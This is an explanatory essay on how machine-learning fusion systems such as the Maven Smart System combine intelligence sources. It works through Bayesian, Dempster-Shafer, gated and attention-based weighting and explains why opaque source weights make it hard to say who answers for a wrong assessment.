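# Machine-learning fusion systems in intelligence analysis and who answers for their assessments

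## What intelligence fusion is and where learned systems are used

Intelligence fusion is the combining of information from several kinds of source into one judgement that an official or commander can act on. For most of its history, analysts have done this work themselves, reading a satellite report, an intercepted call and an informant's account, for example, and writing down what they probably mean together. Since the late 2010s, armed forces and intelligence agencies have given parts of that work to software, much of which relies on statistical patterns fitted to data instead of rules written by engineers. The resulting assessment may be good, but neither the analyst who uses the software nor the official who acts on the assessment can easily see how much each source counted, so it is hard to decide who answers for the assessment if it is wrong.

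### From raw reports to an assessment

Textbooks draw the process as a cycle. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023), a literature review, lists six steps, though agencies label them differently. A decision-maker sets priorities (direction). Agencies gather material (collection). Staff or software translate, transcribe and label it (processing), and analysts judge what it means for the priorities and combine it with what they already have (analysis). The finished product goes to the people who need it (dissemination), and their reactions shape the next round (feedback). The steps are less separate than they look in the diagram. If software labels a shape in a photograph "launcher" during processing, the analyst may receive the label as a fact, with no sign that it was uncertain.

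The material comes from four main kinds of source:

- Imagery: photographs, radar and infrared pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones. It shows what stood where at a given moment, and seldom why.
- Signals intelligence: intercepted communications, and the emissions of radars and other equipment.
- Human intelligence: what agents, informants, prisoners and diplomats report. People can know about intentions. They can also lie, guess, or repeat a rumour.
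- Open sources: news, social media, company and shipping records, commercial satellite pictures. Plentiful, and easy for an adversary to pollute.

Suppose an analyst is asked whether a brigade is moving missiles to a depot near a border. A satellite image shows long trucks under netting, an intercept mentions "the delivery", an informant reports missiles, and a resident has posted a video of a convoy. An all-source assessment draws on all four, and the analyst's job is largely to question them. Did the informant see the trucks, or only the same video, which would make the two reports one? Could the trucks be carrying bridging equipment? Did the adversary want the satellite to see them?

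Collecting more intelligence cannot settle some questions. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide by the British defence ministry's laboratory, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Where a government keeps its missiles is a puzzle, with an answer that someone can check. Whether it intends to use them is closer to a mystery, and an analyst can only estimate the answer.

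### The standards an assessment has to meet

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress wrote requirements for analytic quality into law. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, turns them into rules for American agencies. A government page on the rules, *IC Analytic Standards*, gives June 2023 as the date of their latest approval. Analysis must be objective, free of political influence, timely, and informed by all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which in plain words are these:

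1. Describe how good the sources, data and methods are.
2. Express how uncertain each main judgement is, and explain why.
3. Keep what the sources reported apart from what the analyst assumes or concludes.
4. Examine other explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it.
6. Argue clearly and logically, and include the evidence against.
7. Explain whether the judgement has changed since earlier products.
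8. Be accurate, and do not dodge a hard judgement for fear of being wrong.
9. Use maps, charts and pictures where they help.

The first standard matters most for fusion. Under it, the directive strongly encourages a short summary of the source base that explains which sources are most important to the key judgements. Such a summary describes source weighting, which is how much a source moves the output in a given case. The expectation to explain which sources counted, and how much, therefore predates the software and applies to human analysts too.

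The second standard separates two things that ordinary speech runs together. Probability concerns the event. Analytic confidence concerns how well founded the judgement is: the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, the analyst's grasp of the subject. For probability, analysts must use one of two sets of terms with fixed ranges:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
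| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst with many good, independent reports that point both ways may have high confidence that the odds are about even. With only a single untested informant, the same analyst may judge the missile move likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Software easily blurs this distinction. If a system prints 0.72 next to "missile transfer", the number is at best a probability, and it does not show whether the estimate is based on forty reports or one. Engineers often call such a number a "confidence score",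 which adds to the confusion.

Many armed forces and police services also grade each report before anyone combines it with others. The usual scheme, known as the Admiralty code or the NATO system, gives a letter to the source and a number to the content. The letters run from A (completely reliable) through B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable) and D (not usually reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) through 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true) and 4 (doubtful) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for content that nobody can judge. The two grades are meant to be independent, so a trusted agent can pass on a wild rumour (B5), and a stranger can report something that three other sources confirm (F1). The grades only rank reports, and no rule fixes how much more a B2 report should change a judgement than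 a C3 report. Human analysts decide this by feel, but software needs a numerical weight for each report.

### Four jobs that people call fusion

A fusion system is software that combines information from several sources into one estimate, alert, ranking or text. A learned fusion model is a fusion system that combines sources in a way fitted to data, rather than with weights set by hand. Products sold for fusion do up to four different jobs, and good results at one job are poor evidence of how well a product does the others.

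*Detecting objects in one feed* is the oldest use of learned systems and the easiest to check, because an analyst who doubts a detection can look at the picture. In an experiment that Blanchard and Taddeo describe, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to search satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched human analysts' accuracy of 90% and worked eighty times faster. Detection uses only one kind of source, so it is not strictly fusion, but its output becomes an input to fusion.

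*Linking records to one entity* means deciding that a phone number, a passport scan and a face in a video belong to the same person, or that a radar track and a registration number belong to the same ship. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study commissioned by the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that such methods can find connections across large datasets that people would miss. A wrong link is harder to spot than a wrong detection because it merges different people's records into one convincing file.

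*Scoring a hypothesis or a person* assigns a number to a claim such as "missiles are moving" or "this man is planning an attack". The literature is much less hopeful about this use. Babuta and colleagues expected systems that predict an individual's behaviour to be of limited value for assessing threats, and Blanchard and Taddeo found commentators mostly pessimistic about prediction below the level of whole populations. Both works predate today's models, but so few people carry out attacks that there is still little data to fit a model to, even a larger one.

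*Drafting text from many reports* began with large language models. During the 2026 war with Iran, staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built one tool that picked out and summarised relevant State Department cables and another that summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) relays an interview in which the command's data chief said the work had previously taken four or five people hours. That is his own estimate, and it covers only speed. Choosing what to leave out of a summary also gives some sources more weight than others.

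### The Maven Smart System

The main public example is the Maven Smart System, on which Transportation Command built those tools. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find and track objects in drone and satellite footage. Google was the first technology partner and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then built a full command-and-control platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The system now combines many kinds of feeds on a shared map.

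Published counts of Maven's data feeds differ. In public demonstrations, Palantir has cited more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. Pentagon budget documents, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), describe "thousands of discrete data streams". The two figures need not conflict, since one source can supply many streams. Officials also say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

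Learned models form part of the Maven platform. Image classifiers trained on millions of labelled pictures draw boxes around possible targets, and Palantir integrated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. These accounts leave open whether any model in Maven also weighs an intercept against an image and returns a single probability, or whether the platform puts both on the map and leaves the weighing to the analyst. The difference matters because a learned fusion model would take over source weighting from the analyst.

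James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of people using Maven at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Tom's Hardware reported "more than 20,000" active users in March, which looks out of date. Mazol's phrase "people using Maven" could mean anything from daily users to people with an account. Not all of them do intelligence work. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has described uses in logistics, supply, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

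In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains that this status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) The memo was an instruction to change Maven's status, though some press accounts treat it as the change itself. Harper still described it as an instruction eight days before the deadline.

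Some of the funding is also only planned. The budget line for Maven licences and related work had about $103 million in planned spending for fiscal 2025 and $240 million for 2026. The Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for 2027, including over $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, and plans to request more than $1.9 billion for each of the following four years. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that Congress had not passed the 2027 defence funding by November 2026, when the government was running on a stopgap bill due to expire on 11 December. Most of the larger sums quoted are upper limits. Maven's own contract allows up to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The $10 billion Army agreement covers Palantir products in general, and the Army calls that figure a maximum potential value, not a commitment, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey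 and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Directive 203 applies to the intelligence community, which includes NGA but not the AI office. Analysts at intelligence agencies who work in Maven still write under the nine standards, but the office that now runs the software is not subject to them unless someone designates it otherwise. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing intelligence and a platform for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things", and that Maven could become both.

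The phrase "Palantir's Maven" oversimplifies who supplies and owns the platform. Terrill describes it as government-owned and Palantir-developed, while the budget documents list licence purchases and payments to outside vendors to build applications on it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, one of the suppliers' own suppliers, a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over safety limits on its models. A Reuters report carried in Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), treated the label as a possible complication for Maven. A federal judge later blocked the label permanently, according to Prior (2026) in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*. A user who wants to know why a summary reads as it does may therefore have to ask a company that supplies Maven only indirectly.

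Use of Maven has spread to every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps had limited Maven to selected units on one secret network, but since 1 October 2026 a new licence has let any of its commands open accounts on any network they may use. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit. A joint Navy and Marine Corps project delivers it to major commands, according to ExecutiveGov's *Justin Fanelli Details IT Modernization, Tech Pilot Strategy* (2026). The Army is also buying a separate product, TITAN, a mobile ground station that gathers sensor data for targeting. It expects eight over 18 months from Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, according to Lawrence's *Army's TITAN platform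 moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026).

### Intelligence agencies and allies

The use of learned systems outside the American military is less well documented, partly because of secrecy. Blanchard and Taddeo warn that agencies do not disclose most of their uses, so researchers have to infer a good deal from contracts.

NGA's use of learned systems is the best documented, because it ran much of Maven from 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement in that type of product. If NGA carried this out, software now drafts and disseminates at least one type of product. The announcement is evidence only of intent, and it gives no error rate.

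The public statements from the CIA and GCHQ are older and vaguer. The CIA spoke in 2019 of more than 100 AI initiatives, and GCHQ wrote in 2021 that AI would be at the heart of its future work, but neither statement identifies a deployed fusion system. The study by Babuta and colleagues drew on confidential interviews across the British agencies, but it describes how agencies could use AI, and it found no use that could replace human judgement. Both agencies presumably use a good deal more AI now than they did then, but the published statements do not establish which systems they use.

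Several second-hand accounts agree that NATO uses Maven. Tom's Hardware dates the alliance's purchase to March 2025, and a later issue of Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* names NATO's Allied Command Operations as a user. When Poland signed its own Maven contract on 27 November 2026, Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz defended the purchase by saying that NATO, the United States and Ukraine already had the technology, in a statement reproduced in Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). The Polish deal, under the name Saturn, is worth about $300 million over five years and covers every branch of the armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. France, by contrast, announced in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

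### The case for using such systems

The plainest argument for using learned systems is the volume of material. In 2017 the then director of NGA calculated that it would take 8 million analysts to examine by hand all the imagery the agency would collect over the next twenty years. The figure assumes that every image is worth examining, which is doubtful, but no agency could employ even a small fraction of that number. Dstl's scientists say that volume is a problem with sources of every kind, and that analysts find it hard to judge whether any single piece of material is true when it arrives so fast and in so many forms.

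Officials most often justify these systems by their speed, and the public numbers support that argument. But nearly all of those numbers measure output, such as pages processed, minutes saved or targets identified, rather than whether the assessments got better. Dstl's scientists tried to measure that, but found controlled experiments less helpful than they had hoped, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened if the commander had decided otherwise. Some analysts told them that working with certain AI tools felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

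A less familiar argument for using software rests on the analytic standards themselves. The 2004 law calls for analysis based on all sources of available intelligence, and Directive 203 likewise calls for "all relevant information available". An analyst who can read only two hundred of two hundred thousand reports will miss relevant ones, and which ones will depend on habit or luck. On this view, an agency that declines to use software also breaches a standard, though less visibly, so declining is not the cautious option.

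The argument is sound but incomplete, and it supports some of the four jobs better than others. The same directive also requires analysts to describe their sources, explain the uncertainty, and distinguish what a source reported from what someone concluded from it. Software that searches the two hundred thousand reports and gives the analyst the fifty that matter helps with the rule about using everything, and the analyst can still meet the other requirements. A bare score computed from all two hundred thousand may satisfy that rule while making it impossible to explain which sources mattered.

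Agencies therefore have reasons to use these systems, but three questions remain open. Can analysts and commanders trust the output, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, including when an adversary is feeding the system false reports? Can anyone explain the output, particularly how much each source counted? When an official has acted on a wrong assessment, who answers for it: the analyst, the commander, the agency that bought the system, or the company that built it?

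## How a fusion system combines evidence and where it becomes opaque

Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how evidence should change a probability, is one way to combine reports numerically. Anyone can check its result with a calculator and see what each source contributed, so it is a useful standard for judging learned systems.

### A sum that anyone can check

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a warehouse holds missiles. Before any report about the building arrives, analysts start with a probability of 0.10, called the prior probability, perhaps because about one in ten similar buildings has turned out to hold missiles. Then a satellite image shows long trucks at the loading bay, an intercepted call mentions a delivery, and an informant says he saw missiles.

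Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the warehouse holds missiles than if it does not. The numbers in this example are invented. If such trucks appear at 80% of warehouses with missiles and 20% of those without, the image has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The intercept has a ratio of 3 (0.6/0.2), and the informant's report has a ratio of 5 (0.5/0.1).

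The sum is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, and each report multiplies the odds by its ratio:

1/9 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 60/9

Odds of 60 to 9 are a probability of 60/69, or 0.87, which Directive 203 would call "very likely". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each source a visible weight:

| | Effect on the odds | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
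| Prior | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| Image | × 4 | +1.39 |
| Intercept | × 3 | +1.10 |
| Informant | × 5 | +1.61 |
| Result | 60/9 | +1.90 |

The image adds 1.39 to the log-odds whatever the other two sources report, but its effect on the probability varies. It raises the probability by 21 points (from 0.10 to 0.31) if it comes first and by 24 points (from 0.63 to 0.87) if it comes last. Log-odds are therefore a better way for an analyst to state how much each source counted.

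The prior matters as much as any source, so two analysts who agree about every report can still disagree about the warehouse if they start from different priors. With a prior of 0.01, the same three reports would have produced odds of 60 to 99, or a probability of 0.38, which is "unlikely".

Reports that point the other way enter the same sum. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give the formula for sources that are all equally good. If the prior is h, each source reports "yes" with probability p when the claim is true and q when it is false, and n sources report "yes" while m report "no", then the probability of the claim is

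h / [h + (1 − h) × (q/p)ⁿ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᵐ]

In the warehouse case, if an informant reported no missiles, the ratio would be 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the result would fall to 0.43. His "no" counts for less than his "yes" because he would miss the missiles half the time.

Determining the ratios is harder. Haenni and Hartmann describe a second model that derives them from the source's reliability. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers "yes" with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. An informant who is reliable two times in three, and otherwise answers as if by tossing a coin, has a likelihood ratio of 5. If he is paid for alarming news, and answers "yes" 80% of the time when he is unreliable, the ratio drops to 3.5. The letter grades of the Admiralty code describe how often a source is reliable but not what it tends to report when it is unreliable,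 and a numerical weight depends on both.

Haenni and Hartmann also insist that such a model represents what someone knows about a source, which may differ from how the source behaves. The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent once the truth about the warehouse is fixed, and they are not when two of them share an origin. The calculation can therefore be wrong in several ways, but every number in it is visible, and a reviewer who thinks the informant should be given a 2 can make that change and see that the answer becomes 0.73.

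### Leaving room for ignorance

Bayes' rule needs a prior and two probabilities for every source, and often nobody has them. An analyst who has met an informant once may think that his report gives some reason to believe the missiles are there and no reason to believe they are not. A single probability cannot express this, because an analyst who assigns 0.6 to their presence must assign 0.4 to their absence.

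Dempster-Shafer theory was designed for such cases. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed its mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. The theory divides a total belief of 1 into portions called masses, which can be assigned to groups of possibilities as well as to single ones. For the informant, the analyst might put 0.6 on "missiles" and record ignorance by putting the remaining 0.4 on "missiles or no missiles".

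Each claim then has two values. Belief is the mass that directly supports the claim, and plausibility is all the mass compatible with it. Here "missiles" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1.0, while "no missiles" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. Haenni and Hartmann read the gap between belief and plausibility as a measure of ignorance. The gap is fairly close to analytic confidence as the term is used in Directive 203, though it cannot reflect a weakness in the analyst's logic.

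Dempster's rule combines two sources. Take each set of possibilities to which the first source gives mass and pair it with each such set from the second. Multiply the two masses, and assign the product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1 again:

m(X) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs A, B whose overlap is X] / (1 − K)

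where K is the total conflict.

Suppose the image assigns 0.5 to "missiles" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. It doesn't conflict with the informant's report, so the uncommitted mass shrinks to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and belief in missiles rises to 0.8. If the intercept then assigns 0.5 to "no missiles" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. After scaling, belief in missiles is 0.67 and the plausibility of missiles is 0.83.

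Sources have visible weights here too, at least while they agree. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls defining the weight of evidence from a source with belief p as −log(1 − p), so that the weights of agreeing sources add up. The informant contributes 0.92 and the image 0.69. Shafer required the bodies of evidence to be independent for the rule to apply, meaning that their uncertainties are distinct, a condition much like the Bayesian one.

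Intelligence agencies have used this method in John Lowrance's Structured Evidential Argumentation System, which Shafer says they deployed widely in the American federal government. Analysts entered their judgements on a rating scale. The software discounted doubtful sources by moving part of their mass to "don't know", then combined the analysts' arguments with Dempster's rule. Shafer mentions this in a footnote and gives no results, so it is evidence only that agencies adopted the system.

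### Certainty out of disagreement

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example that has been a problem for the theory ever since. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, use a version in which both doctors think a tumour is unlikely. The first assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a tumour, and the second assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour.

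Three of the four pairs of diagnoses conflict. Meningitis and concussion have a product of 0.81, and the two pairs that combine the tumour with another diagnosis have products of 0.09 each, so K is 0.99. The doctors agree only when both diagnose a tumour, which has a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dempster's rule divides this by 1 − 0.99 to get 1, which makes the tumour certain. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million.

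One reply is that the inputs were at fault. Haenni argued in 2005 that the problem lay in how Zadeh had modelled the situation, according to *Zadeh Example*, a retired statistician's tutorial for a software package. The tutorial then reworks the case. Each doctor considered only two diseases, so the patient's disease must be on at least one of their lists, and the combination should allow that either doctor may be right. With the numbers 0.99 and 0.01, almost all the mass (0.98) goes to "meningitis or concussion", and the tumour's plausibility falls to 0.02.

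The arithmetic supports the view that the problem lies in the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a mass of exactly zero, which rules it out completely. If both are right to do so, only the tumour remains, and multiplying the same numbers under Bayes' rule with equal priors gives the same certainty. But real experts almost never mean that a diagnosis is impossible. If each doctor's opinion is discounted by a tenth, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.41 each and the tumour 0.13, with 0.05 uncommitted.

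Critics do not accept this. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example, not the original. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* criticizes discounting as an ad hoc repair that people apply once they dislike the answer. It also accepts the usual advice to check the level of conflict before trusting the rule, but objects that no theory fixes in advance how much conflict is too much. This is the stronger of the paper's two objections, because a system that fuses thousands of reports a day needs a threshold that somebody has to choose.

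Other researchers changed the rule. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compare several alternatives on the doctors' numbers, and Dezert and colleagues add averaging and a rule called PCR6, which returns conflicting mass to the hypotheses that caused the conflict:

| Rule | Mass on tumour | Where the rest goes |
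|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | nowhere, because the rule discards the conflict |
| Smets | 0.01 | 0.99 on the empty set, a sign that the true answer may be missing from the list |
| Yager | 0.01 | 0.99 on "any of the three" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.01 | 0.81 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.09 on each pair that includes the tumour |
| Averaging | 0.10 | 0.45 each on meningitis and concussion |
| PCR6 | 0.028 | 0.486 each on meningitis and concussion |

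Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter by simulating an electronic circuit. Two branches sent currents through three lamps in the doctors' proportions, and with both branches on, the simulation gave 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. They concluded that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. But currents in such a circuit add up, so the result was bound to be close to the average, and nobody had claimed that the rule describes currents. The simulation therefore doesn't show how an analyst should treat two contradictory witnesses.

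The same paper has a more useful example, in which the sources do not disagree dramatically. In a version adapted to the warehouse, the contents could be missiles, rockets or grain. The first source puts 0.7 on "missiles" and 0.3 on "missiles or rockets". The second puts 0.5 on "missiles or rockets", 0.4 on "grain" and 0.1 on "any of them". Dempster's rule returns the first source's numbers unchanged. The second source's evidence for grain does not count at all, because the first source put no weight on any option that included grain.

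*A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) proposes another replacement for Dempster's rule when evidence is highly conflicting, and defends it partly by arguing that it gives the reasonable answer to an extreme example. After forty-six years of new rules, researchers still have not agreed on one. Dempster's rule may be wrong for a given case, but it is not opaque, because everyone in the dispute can reproduce everyone else's numbers and point to the step they reject.

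### Weights that come from data

Engineers fit a learned fusion model to past cases in which the truth later came out, such as warehouses that inspectors eventually entered, rather than writing down likelihood ratios by hand. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. Before fitting the model, the engineers have to choose the stage at which it combines the sources.

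*Early fusion* combines the sources at the start, giving the model the raw data, or simple measurements of it, as one long input. This works well for a photograph and a radar image of the same spot at the same hour, which the model can compare point by point, but poorly for an image and an informant's letter.

*Intermediate fusion* first passes each source through its own network, an encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers. Another network then processes the lists together. Because the image and the letter now have a common form, the model can pick up connections between them, for instance that the letter describes the trucks in the picture, but few people can read those lists.

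With *late fusion*, a separate model scores each source, and a last step combines the scores. An analyst can inspect each score and ask a specialist about it. But before the scores are combined, a model may discard a detail that seems unimportant within its own source, such as a number plate that also appears in an intercept.

Sources can also drop out before fusion begins. In *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a review for the Swiss defence procurement office, Voutaz (2025) outlines a system that detects an object in satellite imagery, then uses its coordinates to choose which camera footage, phone photographs, social media posts, press articles and radio signals to examine. He leaves open which fusion method would get the most out of these sources. An intercept from another town that mentions the object may never reach the model here, and studying the model's weights would not reveal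 the omission.

The simplest learned combiner is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that often serves as the last step of late fusion:

log-odds = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores of the three sources, and the fitting procedure chooses the starting value b and the weights w. If each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, b is the prior log-odds, and every w equals 1, then the formula is the Bayesian sum from the warehouse example. Fitting can produce weights other than 1. If past cases lead to weights of 0.9 for the image, 0.5 for the intercept and 0.7 for the informant, with b unchanged, the contributions shrink to 1.25, 0.55 and 1.13, and the probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67.

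So a learned model can still be readable. An analyst can see that the intercept added 0.55 in this case and would add the same in any other case where it had the same score. The weight of 0.5 needs careful reading, because it might mean that intercepts are poor evidence, or that they are good evidence that usually repeats what the informant has already reported. A fitted weight measures what a source adds to the others in the training cases, so it may change if engineers add a fourth source and refit the model.

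### When the weights depend on the case

A fixed weight is crude. Satellite images are excellent evidence under a clear sky and nearly worthless through cloud, yet the logistic combiner applies 0.9 to both. Engineers therefore often let the weights vary, with a component called a gate:

log-odds = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + g₃v₃

gᵢ = exp(aᵢ(x)) / [exp(a₁(x)) + exp(a₂(x)) + exp(a₃(x))]

Each v is the log-odds that the model computes from one source alone. Each g is the weight given to that source, and the three weights add up to 1. The weights depend on the scores a₁, a₂ and a₃, which a small network computes from x, all the inputs together. The weight given to the informant therefore depends on the image.

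On two days at the warehouse, one clear and one cloudy, the intercept and the informant's report are word for word the same. On the clear day, the gate gives the image a score of 1, the intercept 0 and the informant 1. On the cloudy day, the image's score drops to −1.

| | Clear day: value v | Clear day: share g | Cloudy day: value v | Cloudy day: share g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
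| Intercept | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Informant | 3.0 | 0.42 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Probability of missiles | | 0.91 | | 0.91 |

The official sees 0.91 on both days. On the clear day, an image and a human source are weighted equally, but on the cloudy day the human source has two thirds of the weight. Directive 203 encourages analysts to explain which sources matter most to a key judgement, and the official can't tell from the number that this has changed.

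Publishing the shares would help, but a share is not the same as source weighting. If the image is removed on the clear day and the other scores stay the same, the intercept's share becomes 0.27, the informant's becomes 0.73, and the probability rises to 0.92. It rises even though the image was evidence for missiles and had 42% of the weight. This gate averages its sources instead of adding them up as Bayes' rule does, so adding a moderately strong source to a stronger one can lower the result.

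The image's influence can be measured in three ways. Its share was 0.42, its term in the sum (g times v) was 0.84 out of 2.27, and removing it changes the probability by about 1.5 percentage points in the unexpected direction. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Under Bayes' rule, a source's term in the sum is the same as the effect of removing it, measured in log-odds. In the gated model the two differ, because changing the image also changes the shares of the other two sources, so part of its influence is attributed to them.

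Attention applies the same idea on a much finer scale. It is the central mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many models that handle images and text together. The input is split into small items, such as patches of a picture and pieces of words. For each item, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a query q and a key k. The share that item i takes from item j is

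exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / [sum of exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d) over all items l]

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and d is their length. Item i then becomes a mixture of information from the items it drew on, and the next layer of the network repeats the operation on the mixtures.

This repetition breaks the link between weights and sources. In the first layer, a weight connects one patch of the satellite image with, say, one word of the intercept. By the tenth layer, the numbers stored at that patch's position also carry information from the intercept and the informant's report, so a large weight on that position no longer means a large weight on the image. A model with 24 layers and 16 attention units in each would produce 384 tables of weights for a single case, and no single row in any of them would represent the informant's report.

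Attribution methods can still calculate how much the informant counted, but someone first has to choose whether to compare the actual case with the same case without an informant, with an informant who denied the missiles, or with a typical informant. The reviewer has to define the informant's influence this way because the model has no single fixed weight for each source that the reviewer could look up.

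### A language model that reads the reports

A language model usually combines evidence through retrieval. Software cuts the agency's reports into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When an analyst asks whether a warehouse holds missiles, the software converts the question into numbers too and fetches the passages, perhaps twenty, whose numbers are most similar. It places them in the model's input with the question and some instructions. The model then writes a judgement one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one.

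Most of the source weighting may happen before the model starts generating text, when the system ranks reports and selects which ones to give it. If the system selects twenty, the twenty-first gets no weight. The ranking measures how closely a report resembles the question rather than how reliable it is, so a rumour that uses the word "missiles" can displace a careful inspection report that describes "long crates". Engineers can add reliability grades to the ranking. If they also log the retrieved passages, this step is fairly easy to check.

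The written assessment is harder to check. Suppose the language model writes that the warehouse "very likely" holds missiles. In the Bayesian calculation, those words would stand for 0.87, a figure derived from a prior and three likelihood ratios. The language model produced "very likely" because those words had a high enough probability of coming next, given all the preceding text, and it did not do the Bayesian calculation. None of the network's billions of numbers needs to represent the likelihood ratio for the informant's report, and no step needs to multiply by that ratio. The weight an auditor asks for may therefore never have existed in the system.

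The draft may still include an explanation of which evidence mattered most. If it contains the sentence "this judgement rests mainly on imagery", the model generated that sentence in the same way as the rest of the text. The explanation could be accurate, but it is not a measurement of what happened inside the model, and a second run with the same reports might produce a different one if the software picks words partly at random.

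The model's training data are another source, but nobody lists them. Voutaz warns that developers trained large language models on vast amounts of web text of unverified quality, and calls such models "peremptory" because they always deliver a result. He lists retrieval as one way to reduce the risk. Retrieval gives the model specific passages to draw on, but cannot guarantee that it draws on nothing else. If the training text contained old news stories about missiles in that district, those stories may have raised the probability that the model would write "very likely", and they won't appear in the list of twenty passages.

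The usual remedy for this opacity is to link to the source reports. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) proposes rating AI systems from 0 to 3 on each of Directive 203's nine standards. In one of its hypothetical examples, a text-summarising system earns a "good" for separating sources from conclusions because it states how many reports it used, links to them, and comes with documentation explaining its data and assumptions. The links are very useful because they let an analyst read the reports and form an independent view. But they only identify the reports the model was given, some of which may have had no effect on its judgement.

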